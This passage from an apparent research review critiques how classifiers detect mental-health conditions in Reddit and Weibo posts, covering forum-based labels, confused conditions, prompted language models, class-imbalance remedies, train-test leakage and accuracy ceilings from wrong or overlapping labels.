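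In *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, Hasan and Saquer combine this dataset with three binary ones from their earlier work. The best F1 scores are 0.93 for detecting suicidal ideation, about 0.98 for bipolar disorder and 0.995 for distinguishing any mental disorder from controls (somewhat lower on forums excluded from training). Hasan and Saquer cite these scores, along with close agreement between annotators, as evidence that the datasets are good. The scores are weak support for this, because deleting ambiguous people raises them whether or not the remaining labels are right.

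A comparison within the suite supports this reading. The bipolar dataset should be difficult because its negative examples include posts from r/depression and r/socialanxiety, but Hasan and Saquer removed users who posted in both the positive and negative classes. They describe no such filter for the suicidal-ideation dataset, whose best score is the lowest among the four binary or multi-class tasks. Other differences between the two datasets could explain some of this, so the comparison is only suggestive.

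### Taking the mental-health vocabulary out

Cohan and colleagues built SMHD to make the task harder. They deleted every post with mental-health vocabulary so that a model couldn't rely on explicit mentions of a condition. A model could still use the topics people post about, so they also matched control users to diagnosed ones. Each control had to have posted in at least one of the same forums as the diagnosed user and written between half and twice as many posts. A diagnosed user who talks about politics is therefore compared with someone else who talks about politics. Some cues remained, since the controls' posts averaged 26 tokens and the diagnosed users' about 46. Even with a user's whole remaining history, the best overall model had an F1 of only 0.28 at identifying the conditions.

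Zanwar and colleagues took their five diagnosed conditions from SMHD and made the task harder again by using one post per user, about 90 words long. Their model had to decide whether the writer had ADHD, anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression or PTSD, even if the post was about a football match or a broken laptop and would have given a psychiatrist very little evidence.

The best model, the combined one, had F1 scores of 0.27 for depression, 0.25 for ADHD, 0.19 for anxiety, 0.18 for bipolar disorder and 0.01 for PTSD. The mean is 0.18, and assigning labels at random in proportion to the class sizes would give about 0.125, so the model learned a little. It labelled 18% of the anxiety posts as ADHD and only 16% as anxiety. It labelled 1% of the PTSD posts correctly and 36% as depression.

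The macro F1 is 0.31 rather than 0.18 because of the scores for stress (0.77) and the controls (0.54). Zanwar and colleagues infer that the language of stress differs from that of diagnosed disorders, but differences between the datasets could also explain these scores. The stress posts came from Dreaddit, a separate dataset that crowd workers had rated for stress. SMHD's deletion rule did not apply to them, so they still discussed whatever was stressing their writers. When the model misclassified a stress post, it nearly always labelled it a control, and almost half the controls also came from Dreaddit. This pattern would be expected if the model partly recognised which dataset a post came from.

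Macro F1 also hid a trade-off here. One of the component models had a macro F1 of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.14 for PTSD. The combined model scored best overall but almost completely failed to identify PTSD.

Zanwar and colleagues criticise the forum-labelled datasets for making classification "relatively easy", since a classifier can use explicit mentions of a condition. Murarka and colleagues had already tested how much such mentions matter by deleting the name of the correct condition from each test post, so that a bipolar user's "I'm definitely bipolar" became "I'm definitely". Their trained model's F1 on the posts fell from 0.86 to 0.75. When they replaced the name with that of a different condition, it fell to 0.57.

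The model therefore relies only partly on the names. It identified ADHD and PTSD best, even though more of the posts in those two classes mention depression or anxiety than mention ADHD or PTSD. Some of the drop may also come from the deletions themselves, which leave broken sentences unlike anything in the training data.

Even without the names, classifiers could still be relying on simple vocabulary. Ameer and colleagues gave two basic statistical classifiers the frequencies of 1,000 words and short phrases, and both scored 0.80 on Murarka's posts, compared with 0.83 for RoBERTa. Word and phrase counts are therefore enough to achieve most of RoBERTa's score on this dataset.

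That result also casts doubt on Hasan and colleagues' conclusion that a model must interpret words in context. They based it on LSTMs, an older type of neural network, which they trained on fixed representations of words. F1 was below 0.30 in every category and often zero. But Ameer and colleagues got 0.77 from an LSTM and 0.80 from plain word counts on a similar task, so a fault in the training is a more likely explanation for the low scores.

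In *MATCHA*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared forum posts with ordinary ones on Weibo, a large Chinese platform whose themed communities, called Super-Topics, work much like subreddits. They found people who had posted in the communities for seven disorders, and collected both their community posts and the posts on their own timelines. A model given the community posts had an average macro F1 of 0.953, and one given the timeline posts had 0.842.

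Explicit references to a disorder or its treatment appeared in 20% of community posts and 5% of timeline posts. Hiding them lowered the scores by only 0.017 and 0.009 respectively, so the drop from 0.953 to 0.842 must come mostly from subtler differences in what people write about in each place.

An F1 of 0.842 on everyday posts is still far above any of Zanwar and colleagues' results, and much of the difference comes from the study's design. Jin and colleagues had up to about 100 timeline posts per user at each collection. They found control users by searching for everyday words such as "breakfast" and "hot pot", so the controls' posts may differ in topic from those of the other users. The 0.842 is also an average of separate results for each disorder, so it is probably closer to a score on a series of yes-or-no tests than on a single choice among seven options. The labels are based on who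 took part in a community, which Jin and colleagues make clear is not a diagnosis.

MindSET, the newer Reddit dataset with self-reported diagnoses, does not fit this explanation well. Mankarious and colleagues removed mental-health content by the same method used for SMHD, yet their F1 scores for separating one condition from controls range from 0.75 to 0.89. The original SMHD scores for the same conditions were 0.44 to 0.57, and later researchers reached 0.70 to 0.76 on a subset of SMHD.

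Mankarious and colleagues attribute MindSET's higher scores to cleaner data and better models. Having fewer controls may also have helped. SMHD had about nine controls for each diagnosed user, and MindSET had four or five. Suppose a model finds half the diagnosed users and wrongly flags 4% of controls. With 100 diagnosed users and 900 controls, it correctly identifies 50 users and wrongly flags 36, for an F1 of 0.54. With 450 controls, the same model wrongly flags 18, and its F1 rises to 0.60. If the test sets keep those ratios, the difference in controls could explain a few points of the gap in F1, but not thirty.

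The best model on MindSET was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and here worked from word counts. It beat the language model BERT by 8 to 12 points on every condition, which also suggests that the filter may have missed particular words that reveal some users' diagnoses. Cohan and colleagues warned that their own list of terms couldn't guarantee that every such word was removed. MindSET's improvement is hard to interpret until someone runs one model on both datasets with the same ratio of controls.

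Together, the experiments suggest why scores range from 0.31 to 0.95, though nobody has changed one factor at a time across the whole range. Deleting condition names from forum posts lowers the score by about 0.11, and moving from forum posts to timelines lowers it by about the same amount. The rest of the gap probably comes from classifying a single short post, using matched controls and keeping people with several conditions in the data.

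### Conditions that the models confuse

In the forum-labelled studies, the control class is the easiest to identify. When Murarka and colleagues gave RoBERTa both the title and the text of each post, it didn't label a single illness post in the test set as "none". They concluded that the system, once in use, would never miss posts from people seeking help. The test couldn't show that, because the controls came from forums on subjects such as music, travel, politics and mathematics. In Zanwar and colleagues' data, where the controls wrote about the same sorts of things as the other groups, the best model recognised 54% of the controls.

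Islam and colleagues found that the separation between "none" texts and stress or depression texts exists before any training for the task. They used RoBERTa to convert each text into a list of numbers, then had an algorithm sort the lists into six groups without seeing the labels. Nearly all of the 706 "none" texts fell into one group, while the stress and depression texts were spread across several.

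Among the conditions, classifiers usually do worst on depression and anxiety. RoBERTa's F1 on Murarka's posts and titles was 0.84 for depression and 0.86 for anxiety, compared with 0.91 for ADHD. When it misclassified a post about another illness, it nearly always labelled it depression or anxiety, and it often confused these two with each other. Ameer and colleagues also found weak results for both. They report an F1 of 0.70 for depression, but their precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.83 give 0.79, which makes anxiety the lowest-scoring category in their study.

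Murarka and colleagues offer two reasons for the model's weaker results on depression and anxiety. Posts about these conditions were the shortest, which gave the model less text to work with. PTSD posts were 53% longer than depression posts on average. The words "depression" and "anxiety" are also poor clues because people with other conditions use them too. "Depression" appeared in 31% of the bipolar posts and 12% of the PTSD posts, and "anxiety" in 20% of the PTSD posts.

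Some of the model's errors look like sensible readings of the posts. In one r/anxiety post, the writer describes fidgeting at an eyebrow appointment and doodling in class to concentrate, and the model labelled it ADHD. In a control post, someone who sleeps badly on planes and is thinking about medication asks how to get through a 17-hour flight without going crazy, and the model labelled it anxiety. Murarka and colleagues acknowledge that the official label may not match the illness a post describes, and say they would need experts to settle it.

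Depression and suicidal ideation are the other pair that models confuse. Islam and colleagues represented texts as vectors, and the average depression vector and the average suicidal vector had a similarity of 0.93, the highest of any pair, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Most of their trained model's errors on either category were confusions with the other.

Islam and colleagues also extracted typical phrases from the misread posts. Depression posts that the model called suicidal included "suicide hotline" and "help suicidal friends", though the second phrase seems to be about someone else's risk. Suicidal posts that it called depression included "cutting felt good" and "suicide attempts", so some of the misses contained explicit warning signs. One of the false alarms was a post from r/depression that mentions a suicide hotline and prolonged distress. They regard that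 error as clinically favourable, which seems reasonable, since the label shows only that the writer posted in r/depression rather than r/SuicideWatch.

Zanwar and colleagues' ensemble doesn't fit this pattern, because it confused anxiety mainly with ADHD, and PTSD mainly with depression. There is little reason to expect errors to follow symptoms once the text no longer mentions them. The model also assigned the depression label most often, which would add to the posts from other conditions mislabeled as depression.

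### Prompted language models

All the classifiers described so far learned from labelled examples. Researchers can also instruct a large language model such as GPT-5 to classify a post by choosing from a list of categories. This is called zero-shot prompting if the instruction contains no examples and few-shot prompting if it contains a few.

Islam and colleagues tested zero-shot prompts on their six categories and got a macro F1 of 0.58 for DeepSeek and 0.56 for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Adding three examples per category hardly changed these scores. Their trained RoBERTa scored 0.84, and even a simple classifier using RoBERTa's representations of the texts scored about 0.73.

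Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025), in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, found the opposite ranking in a three-way classification of depression, anxiety and PTSD. GPT-5.5, which they added to their comparison alongside the older GPT-4o, scored highest.

| Macro F1 | Six categories, Islam and colleagues | Five categories (no stress), Islam and colleagues | Three conditions, Kim, Imieye and Yin |
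|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained model | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| DeepSeek, zero-shot | 0.579 | 0.694 | |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.562 | 0.692 | |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.561 | 0.662 | |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | | | 0.855 |
| GPT-5.5, zero-shot | | | 0.876 |

GPT-4o scored far higher on the three-condition task than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did on the six-category one, even though it is older, so newer models aren't the main reason the scores differ. The tasks differ in several ways.

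The three-condition test has no control, stress or suicidal ideation class. Models therefore don't have to tell depression posts from suicidal ones, which even a trained model struggles to do, or handle stress, which hurt the prompted models most. When Islam and colleagues dropped stress, macro F1 rose by 0.10 to 0.13 for the prompted models and by 0.03 for RoBERTa.

A reader would have trouble guessing which posts are labeled stress, because the category mixes such different texts. A prompted model might reasonably label a line about an overdue bill "none", or a post about an abusive partner PTSD. A model trained on about two thousand examples learns that both are labeled stress in this dataset.

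The scores fit this explanation. DeepSeek's macro recall in the six-category test was 0.66 but its accuracy was 0.59, which means it did worse on the two big categories, stress and depression, than on the small ones. RoBERTa did better on the big categories than on the small ones.

The instructions differed too. Islam and colleagues told the models to answer "none" if they saw no sign of a mental-health problem and "Unknown" if they weren't confident. No post has "Unknown" as its correct label, so every such answer counts as an error, though the option would be sensible in a real system. Kim, Imieye and Yin told the models to act as a mental health expert and choose from the listed conditions. Their posts were also longer, averaging 253 words in the larger of their two datasets, many times the length of Islam and colleagues' typical stress text.

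Kim, Imieye and Yin also compared GPT-5.5 with weaker trained models. They trained only simple classifiers on fixed representations of the text, and didn't retrain a whole language model such as RoBERTa on the task. In Islam and colleagues' experiment, models retrained this way scored about 0.10 higher than the simple classifiers. The same gain would have put a trained model level with GPT-5.5 or slightly ahead of it.

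Two further results suggest that prompted models do best when a reader can tell the label from the text. In Kim, Imieye and Yin's binary test, GPT-5.5 was about 97% accurate at separating depression posts from other people's personal stories. But on four grades of depression severity, it did clearly worse than a trained classifier that was only 58% accurate. The boundary between "mild" and "moderate" depends partly on how the people who labelled the dataset chose to draw it, and a model has to see examples to learn it.

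*Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) covers a different task, naming the emotions in posts about depression, where each post can have several. With no training on the task, the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 had a macro F1 of 0.70, only 0.05 below the best models trained for it. Readers can usually recognize sadness and hopelessness from a post's text, but often can't tell which forum it came from.

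This complicates the comparison between trained and prompted models. RoBERTa's lead in the six-category test shows that it predicts Islam and colleagues' labels better, but those labels mostly record where people posted. Neither team had anyone reread the posts where the prompted models disagreed with the labels, so it's unclear how many of GPT-5's errors were misreadings and how many were like the r/depression post about a suicide hotline.

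## Unequal class sizes: what the remedies do and how studies handle them

In Islam and colleagues' six-category test, RoBERTa had its lowest F1 scores on anxiety and PTSD, the two smallest categories. Size can't be the only reason, because "none" was also small and had the highest score. But training on unequal classes does bias a model towards the common labels, and researchers have several ways to correct for this.

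### Why training favours the large classes

In an invented training set of 100 posts, 90 are labelled depression and 10 are labelled PTSD. The word "nightmares" appears in 18 of the depression posts and 8 of the PTSD posts. If this word is the only clue the model can use, the model has to give all 26 posts that contain it the same probability, p, of being PTSD.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its probabilities fit the labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, added up over all posts. For a PTSD post this is −ln p, and for a depression post it is −ln(1 − p). For the 26 posts:

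loss = −8 ln p − 18 ln(1 − p)

For posts containing "nightmares", the loss is 30.8 at p = 0.8 and 18.0 at p = 0.5. It is lowest, at 16.0, when p = 8 ÷ 26, or 0.31. For the 74 posts without the word, the best value of p is 2 ÷ 74, or 0.03. Both values are below 0.5, so a model that picks the more probable label will classify every post as depression. It is 90% accurate but identifies none of the PTSD posts, even though "nightmares" is four times as common in PTSD posts as in depression posts.

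The probabilities are correct, since 8 of the 26 posts are labelled PTSD. The problem is picking the more likely label, which treats a missed PTSD post as no worse than a false alarm.

Unequal classes in the test set affect scores such as precision, which depends on how common a class is, but not what the model learns. Researchers can therefore balance the training data if it helps, but the test data should keep the class proportions expected in use. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (2025) merges ten datasets into 274,150 posts, removes exact duplicates, splits the rest, and only then balances the training set.

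### What each remedy changes

**Class weights** multiply the loss on the rare class. With a weight of 9 on PTSD posts, the loss for the 26 posts becomes −9 × 8 ln p − 18 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 72 ÷ 90, or 0.8. The model now labels all 26 posts PTSD, so it finds 8 of the 10 PTSD posts but wrongly flags 18 depression posts.

**Random oversampling** copies posts from the rare class. Nine copies of each PTSD post give the same loss as a weight of 9. **Undersampling** discards posts from the common class. Keeping 10 of the 90 depression posts would leave about two with the word "nightmares", so p would again be about 0.8, but the model would learn nothing from the other 80.

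**Moving the threshold** does not change the training. The model still outputs probabilities of 0.31 and 0.03, but the researchers label a post "PTSD" whenever the probability is above 0.1. This flags the same 26 posts as the weighted model.

**Focal loss** reduces the weight of posts that the model already gets right. It multiplies each post's loss by (1 − q)², where q is the probability the model gave to the correct label (the exponent can vary, but 2 is usual). A post with q = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and a post with q = 0.1 keeps 81%. Rare classes benefit only if their posts are harder to classify. In the example, the best p rises from 0.31 to about 0.42, so the model still labels everything depression unless the researchers also add class weights. Focal loss can also increase the effect of wrong forum labels. A post in r/depression about somebody else's illness is hard to classify because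 its label is wrong, so focal loss gives it a larger share of the total loss.

| Method | Probability of PTSD with "nightmares" | Probability without it | PTSD posts found | Depression posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Focal loss alone | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Class weight of 9 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Nine copies of each PTSD post | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
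| Undersampling to 10 depression posts | about 0.80 | about 0.20 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| No remedy in training, threshold of 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 |

**SMOTE** (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates new examples instead of copying old ones. It takes a rare-class example, picks one of its five nearest neighbours in the same class, and places a new point somewhere on the line between them:

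new = x + λ (neighbour − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

SMOTE works on numbers, so a post must first become a list of them, such as word counts. If one PTSD post uses "nightmares" four times and its neighbour uses it twice, a new example a quarter of the way from the first to the second (λ = 0.25) uses it 3.5 times, which no real post could do. Word counts also run to thousands of columns. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, describe a 2013 study of data with that many columns, in which SMOTE did little to correct the bias towards the large class and undersampling worked better for most algorithms.

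**Text augmentation** produces new posts that are more or less readable. The cyberbullying study replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. Language models can also generate paraphrases. Either way, the new posts describe the same people and events as the old ones. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, used a Reddit-based collection that contained 500 original schizophrenia posts and 34,500 altered versions of them, or about 70 texts in total for each original.

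### The price

In the example, 31% of the posts that the weighted model labels PTSD are labelled correctly, and its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The weighting may still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm a missed case does.

The second, less visible cost is that the probabilities become distorted. The weighted model gives an 80% probability of PTSD for posts where the real share is 31%, which would badly mislead a moderator who saw "80%" next to a post. In a case this simple, the distortion is easy to undo. The odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and dividing them by the weight of 9 gives 0.44, which is a probability of 0.31. But Intharah and colleagues report simulations by other researchers in which recalibration could not always repair the probabilities. In their own search of the medical literature, they found 14 studies that compared the probabilities of models trained with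 and without oversampling. Oversampling made the probabilities worse in nine, did no harm in four and had mixed effects in one.

If weights, copies and thresholds can all lead to the same decisions, more complicated methods should be judged by what they add. The evidence that SMOTE adds anything is weak. Intharah and colleagues compared it with doing nothing on a collection of public datasets, using several algorithms. SMOTE gave a higher G-mean, the square root of the product of the two classes' recalls, in 83.5% of the comparisons, but a higher AUC, which covers every threshold, in only 49.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from shifting the threshold. With two strong algorithms, moving the threshold directly gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did, without changing the probabilities.

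A 2019 benchmark by Kovács, which Intharah and colleagues also discuss, does support SMOTE. Across 104 datasets, average AUC was higher with SMOTE for all four algorithms. For a support vector machine, for instance, it was 0.900 with SMOTE and 0.857 without. The benchmark includes no class weights, no tuned threshold and none of the strongest algorithms, so it can't show whether SMOTE is better than the simpler remedies.

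This evidence all comes from tables of numbers rather than text, and a language model such as RoBERTa may respond differently. Intharah and colleagues cite similar findings for neural networks, which learned features at least as well from unbalanced data. In that work, rebalancing mainly helped the last step, where the network turns features into a label. In mental-health research, Cao and colleagues credit SMOTE with improving results on the smaller classes in the six forum models of Kim and colleagues, but those models still did badly on schizophrenia and autism.

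### Copies on both sides of the split

Oversampling makes test scores misleading when researchers do it before they separate the training posts from the test posts. Suppose they duplicate each PTSD post until there are nine copies, then put a random 80% of all the posts into training. The chance that none of a test post's eight duplicates is in the training data is 0.2⁸, or about one in 400,000. The model has therefore already seen nearly every PTSD test post and can label it from memory. Even with only one duplicate of each post, the chance that a test post's duplicate is in the training data is 80%.

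Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, examined this mistake in research on premature birth. Many studies had reported near-perfect predictions from a public dataset of recordings from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Eleven of these studies appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all eleven with and without the mistake, and the scores were no longer near-perfect when they split the data first. When a reviewer called the error quite obvious, they replied that many studies containing it had still passed review at high-profile journals.

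Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, show how oversampling before splitting the data can inflate scores. They used Reddit posts of at least 500 words, with six forum labels. Researchers commonly cut such long posts into chunks, oversample the chunks from small classes, and then split the chunks at random. This puts chunks of the same post, and exact copies of chunks, in both the training and test data. With this leakage, the macro F1 was about 0.96. When Hammad and Rababah split the posts first, oversampled only the training part and scored whole posts, it was 0.67. Giving more weight to clinically relevant chunks had seemed to help under the first procedure, but that advantage disappeared under the second. Leakage can therefore mislead researchers about which method is better, as well as inflate the scores.

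Altered copies are harder to catch than exact ones. Boulila and colleagues split their 262,276 texts at random into training and test data, then looked for leaks between the two. A search for near-identical wording flagged 29.1% of the test texts. They then matched each altered text to the original it most resembled, and found that 50.2% of the test texts came from the same original as a training text. This was true of every schizophrenia text, 99.5% of the anxiety texts and 94.7% of the depression texts, but none of the suicidal texts, because that class had not been augmented. Of the test texts that the wording search did not flag, 30% still came from the same original as a training text.

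They then made a new split that kept each original together with all its versions, and tested only on originals. The F1 for schizophrenia fell from close to 1 to between 0.62 and 0.77 depending on the model, give or take about 0.08.

Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because schizophrenia texts also became rarer in the test set, which lowers precision. They made up 13.3% of the test texts in the random split but only 0.3% (75 of 22,380) in the new one. A model that found 80% of the schizophrenia posts and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others would have an F1 of 0.88 on the old mix and 0.67 on the new one, with no leak in either. Hammad and Rababah's comparison has the same weakness, because their corrected test set also lost its artificial balance. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) uses a cleaner design to study duplicates on social media. It removes training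 posts that match a test post and leaves the test set unchanged, so the test set's class mix can't affect the comparison.

Boulila and colleagues' main result also depended heavily on the 75 schizophrenia posts, the smallest class. Combining three models raised macro F1 by 0.021 over the best single model, and 71% of that gain came from schizophrenia. On the other three classes alone, macro F1 rose by 0.008.

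A dataset can contain duplicates even without oversampling. *On-device Federated Learning in Smartphones for Detecting Depression from Reddit Posts* (2024) uses a public dataset of posts graded by severity of depression. Its training set has 8,891 entries, but only 2,720 are distinct. A second set, for checking models during development, has 4,481 distinct posts. Other researchers removed the duplicates and merged the two sets, which left 7,006 posts. That is 195 fewer than the two counts combined, apparently because that many posts were in both sets.

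### A comparison on seven unequal categories

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient or Powerful?*, tested how much model choice matters on a badly unbalanced dataset. Most of them had also worked on Cao and colleagues' review of biases in this research, and they avoided several of the faults it lists. They used 52,681 statements from a collection on the dataset-sharing site Kaggle, which combines several sources from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook.

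| Category | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16,343 | 31.0% |
| Depression | 15,404 | 29.2% |
| Suicidal | 10,652 | 20.2% |
| Anxiety | 3,841 | 7.3% |
| Bipolar | 2,777 | 5.3% |
| Stress | 2,587 | 4.9% |
| Personality disorder | 1,077 | 2.0% |

They used 60% of the statements for training, 20% for choosing each model's settings and 20% for testing. Four of the six models were conventional: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. These models used the frequencies of 1,000 words and word pairs as input. The other two were neural networks, ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) and a GRU, which reads text one word at a time. They trained the neural networks with a class-weighted loss and included class weights in the search over settings for some of the conventional models.

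On the seven categories, weighted F1 ranged from 0.748 for the random forest to 0.784 for ALBERT. When the researchers merged the six conditions into "abnormal", the range was 0.935 to 0.958. Logistic regression scored 0.750 on the seven categories and took three minutes to tune, against nearly six hours for ALBERT. Ding and colleagues conclude that simple models remain a sensible choice for datasets of this size, and the results support this.

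Ding and colleagues' results are less informative about the small categories. They chose each model's settings by weighted F1, and the three largest categories make up 80% of that score. A model that got every personality-disorder statement wrong would lose about two points at most, so choosing settings this way did little to favor class weights that helped such a small group. They also don't report an F1 for each category. Their results by category are a confusion matrix and a set of AUC values for LightGBM, where the average of 0.97 conceals a low of 0.90 for depression.

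Ding and colleagues write that the model often confused depression with personality disorder, and labelled suicidal statements as depression. They attribute some errors to the small size of the bipolar and personality-disorder categories. But they number the categories inconsistently. Category 6 is personality disorder in the error analysis, but in an earlier passage about the same confusion matrix it is "suicidal", with stress as category 5 and normal as category 3. The earlier numbering is alphabetical, which is how the software they used normally assigns numbers. If it is right, the model mainly confused depression with suicidal statements, the same pair that Islam and colleagues' model had trouble separating, and the paper contains little evidence about personality disorder.

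Ding and colleagues suggest that some errors may also arise because the labels don't mean the same thing throughout the dataset. Each source had its own purpose and definitions, and they think that merging them probably raised the error rate for depression, stress and suicidal ideation. They recommend having experts check the data, or collecting new data under one set of rules. Definitions can also differ between studies that use the same data. Boulila and colleagues' collection includes this Kaggle dataset, but with "bipolar" relabelled as depression and "stress" as anxiety, so a statement that counts as bipolar disorder in one study counts as depression in the other.

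### What reviews of the research found

Most of the 47 studies in Cao and colleagues' review are about depression. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, 2023) covers 164 papers published between 2013 and 2021. It also summarises an earlier review of 75 studies by Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), who checked whether each study reported five basic items: the number of data points, the number of variables, the algorithm, at least one validation method, and a performance measure.

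| Review | Studies | Practice | Studies that did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 47 | Tuned the settings of every model they compared | 13 (27.7%) |
| | | Used a separate test set or cross-validation | 39 (83%) |
| | | Reported recall, precision, F1 or AUC | 35 (74.5%) |
| | | Did this and also rebalanced the data | 9 (19%) |
| Di Cara | 164 | Described their validation at least partly | 134 (81.7%) |
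| | | Gave enough detail for someone to repeat the study | 44 (26.8%) |
| Chancellor and De Choudhury | 75 | Reported all five basic items | 42% |

The low figure for tuning matters most when a paper claims that one model outperforms others. Cao and colleagues describe a study that tuned its preferred model but left the competitors, including a random forest, on default settings, so the preferred model may have done better because of the tuning. Cao and colleagues also name three studies that reported high accuracy without mentioning any remedy for unequal classes.

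Di Cara's review gives no count for tuning because the papers reported it so poorly. Some of the Twitter datasets had many more cases than controls, the reverse of real life, and Di Cara warns that accuracy overstates performance on these too. The papers also rarely explained how the data were split among training, validation and testing, so leakage is hard to rule out.

He, He and Liu (2026), in *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, reviewed 136 journal articles published from 2021 onwards and still found substantial differences in how studies validate and score their models. They excluded articles that lacked performance figures or key details of the method, so reporting across the full literature is probably worse.

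A study can pass most of these checks and still have leaked information from its test set into training. Cao and colleagues checked whether each study had a test set and whether it rebalanced its data, but not which it did first. The best available estimate of how often this leak occurs comes from outside mental health. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers from many fields that had used SMOTE or similar methods, and read 110 of them in full. Forty-one reported resampling only the training data, 46 had resampled everything before splitting, and 23 didn't specify. Weighted to represent all such papers, these counts give a leak rate of about 37% (95% interval 26% to 48%). They found no sign that the rate was falling over time.

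## How label quality and overlapping conditions limit the score

A clean data split and sensible class weights make a score more trustworthy, but the score still measures agreement with the dataset's labels. Some of those labels are wrong, and some posts have more than one correct label. Each problem creates an accuracy ceiling, the highest score even a perfect model could get, and we can calculate both with simple algebra.

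### What a perfect model would score

Suppose a dataset has K categories, each test label is correct with probability q, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 categories, whatever the model predicts. Let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of posts for which it picks the right category, whether or not the label is correct.

The model's answer can match the label in two ways. Both can be right, which has probability aq. Both can also be wrong in the same way. The chance that both are wrong is (1 − a)(1 − q), and the wrong label then coincides with the model's wrong answer one time in K − 1. Adding the two gives:

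measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) ÷ (K − 1)

With six categories, q = 0.9 and a = 0.88, the score is 0.792 + 0.002, or 0.79. A model that classifies 88% of posts correctly therefore scores about 79%. For a perfect model, a is 1 and the last term disappears, so the score is q, here 90%.

Under these assumptions, measured accuracy rises in a straight line with true accuracy, so wrong labels lower the scores but don't change which model ranks first. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) formally states the main assumption, which is that once we know a post's true category, its text gives no further information about which label it received. This is plainly false for forum labels. A post in r/bipolar that begins "my husband" is much more likely to have a wrong label than one that begins "my lithium", and a model can learn to use those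 words.

If a model scores above q for reasons other than chance, the assumption has failed. If 10 of 100 test posts have wrong labels and a model matches 95 of the 100 labels, it must have matched at least five of the wrong ones. It could do that by learning a pattern in the errors, for instance that worried spouses who write about mania get the label "bipolar". The same rule produced the training and test labels, so the model learns the rule's errors in training, and repeating them in the test raises its score.

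*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes this problem in a classifier unrelated to mental health. Its training and test labels came from the same source and so contained the same kind of error. A second language model, from a different family, relabelled the 1,065 test items and disagreed with 37 of the labels (3.5%). Random errors at that rate would lower the classifier's accuracy by about 0.1 points, while the same number of errors between easily confused categories would lower it by about 1.3 points. Depression and anxiety are also easily confused.

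Wrong labels also tend to fall on the posts that are hardest to classify, and the formula fails in that case too. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the measured score then depends on how closely the model's mistakes are related to the label errors. Suppose all the wrong labels fall on a difficult fifth of the posts, where half the labels are wrong, and the model classifies 40% of those posts and all the other posts correctly. Then q is still 0.9 and a is still 0.88, but the measured accuracy is 0.85 instead of 0.79. Calculating true accuracy from a measured score therefore requires knowing where the wrong labels are.

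### When a post fits two conditions

The woman's post in the invented example fits anxiety and depression about equally well. Its label, "anxiety", is reasonable, but a model that answers "depression" is marked wrong.

Suppose a share c of posts fits two conditions equally well, and the text gives no clue to which one the dataset recorded. The best possible model gets every other post right and guesses correctly on half of these:

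best accuracy = (1 − c) + c ÷ 2 = 1 − c ÷ 2

If 20% of posts are ambiguous in this way, the ceiling is 90%, and if 40% are, it is 80%.

When the ambiguous posts aren't split evenly between two conditions, the classifier does worse on the rarer one. If 70 of 100 such posts are labeled depression and 30 PTSD, the most accurate strategy is to predict depression for all 100, which misses every PTSD post, as in the "nightmares" example. More PTSD data would not help, because the two groups of posts read the same.

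The formula can also be used to calculate, from a model's accuracy, the largest share of posts that could be ambiguous in this sense. The six-category model of Islam and colleagues was 87.9% accurate, so at most about 24% of its test posts could have been ambiguous. For a score of 95%, the limit is 10%. But these limits assume that nothing in the text reveals the recorded label. If r/depression posts are longer than r/Anxiety posts or share a forum's in-jokes, a model can use those differences to pick the recorded label without any more information about the writer's health.

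### How often people have two disorders

Nobody seems to have measured c for any of these datasets. The closest available evidence is the rate of comorbidity (having more than one disorder), which varies between surveys.

*Co-occurring mental and substance use disorders in Australia 2020–2022* (Sunderland, Vescovi and colleagues, 2024) uses a national survey of 15,893 households that included a standard diagnostic interview. *Comorbidity and temporal associations between mental disorders among college students* covers students in several countries, though only about 21% of those invited responded. *Combinations of mental disorders and their association with mortality* uses questionnaires from UK Biobank. The student percentages in this table are calculated from the published breakdown.

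| Survey | Period | Share with two or more disorders, among people with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Australian adults | past 12 months | 46% |
| College students | past 12 months | 53% |
| College students | lifetime | 59% |
| UK Biobank volunteers | lifetime | 29% |

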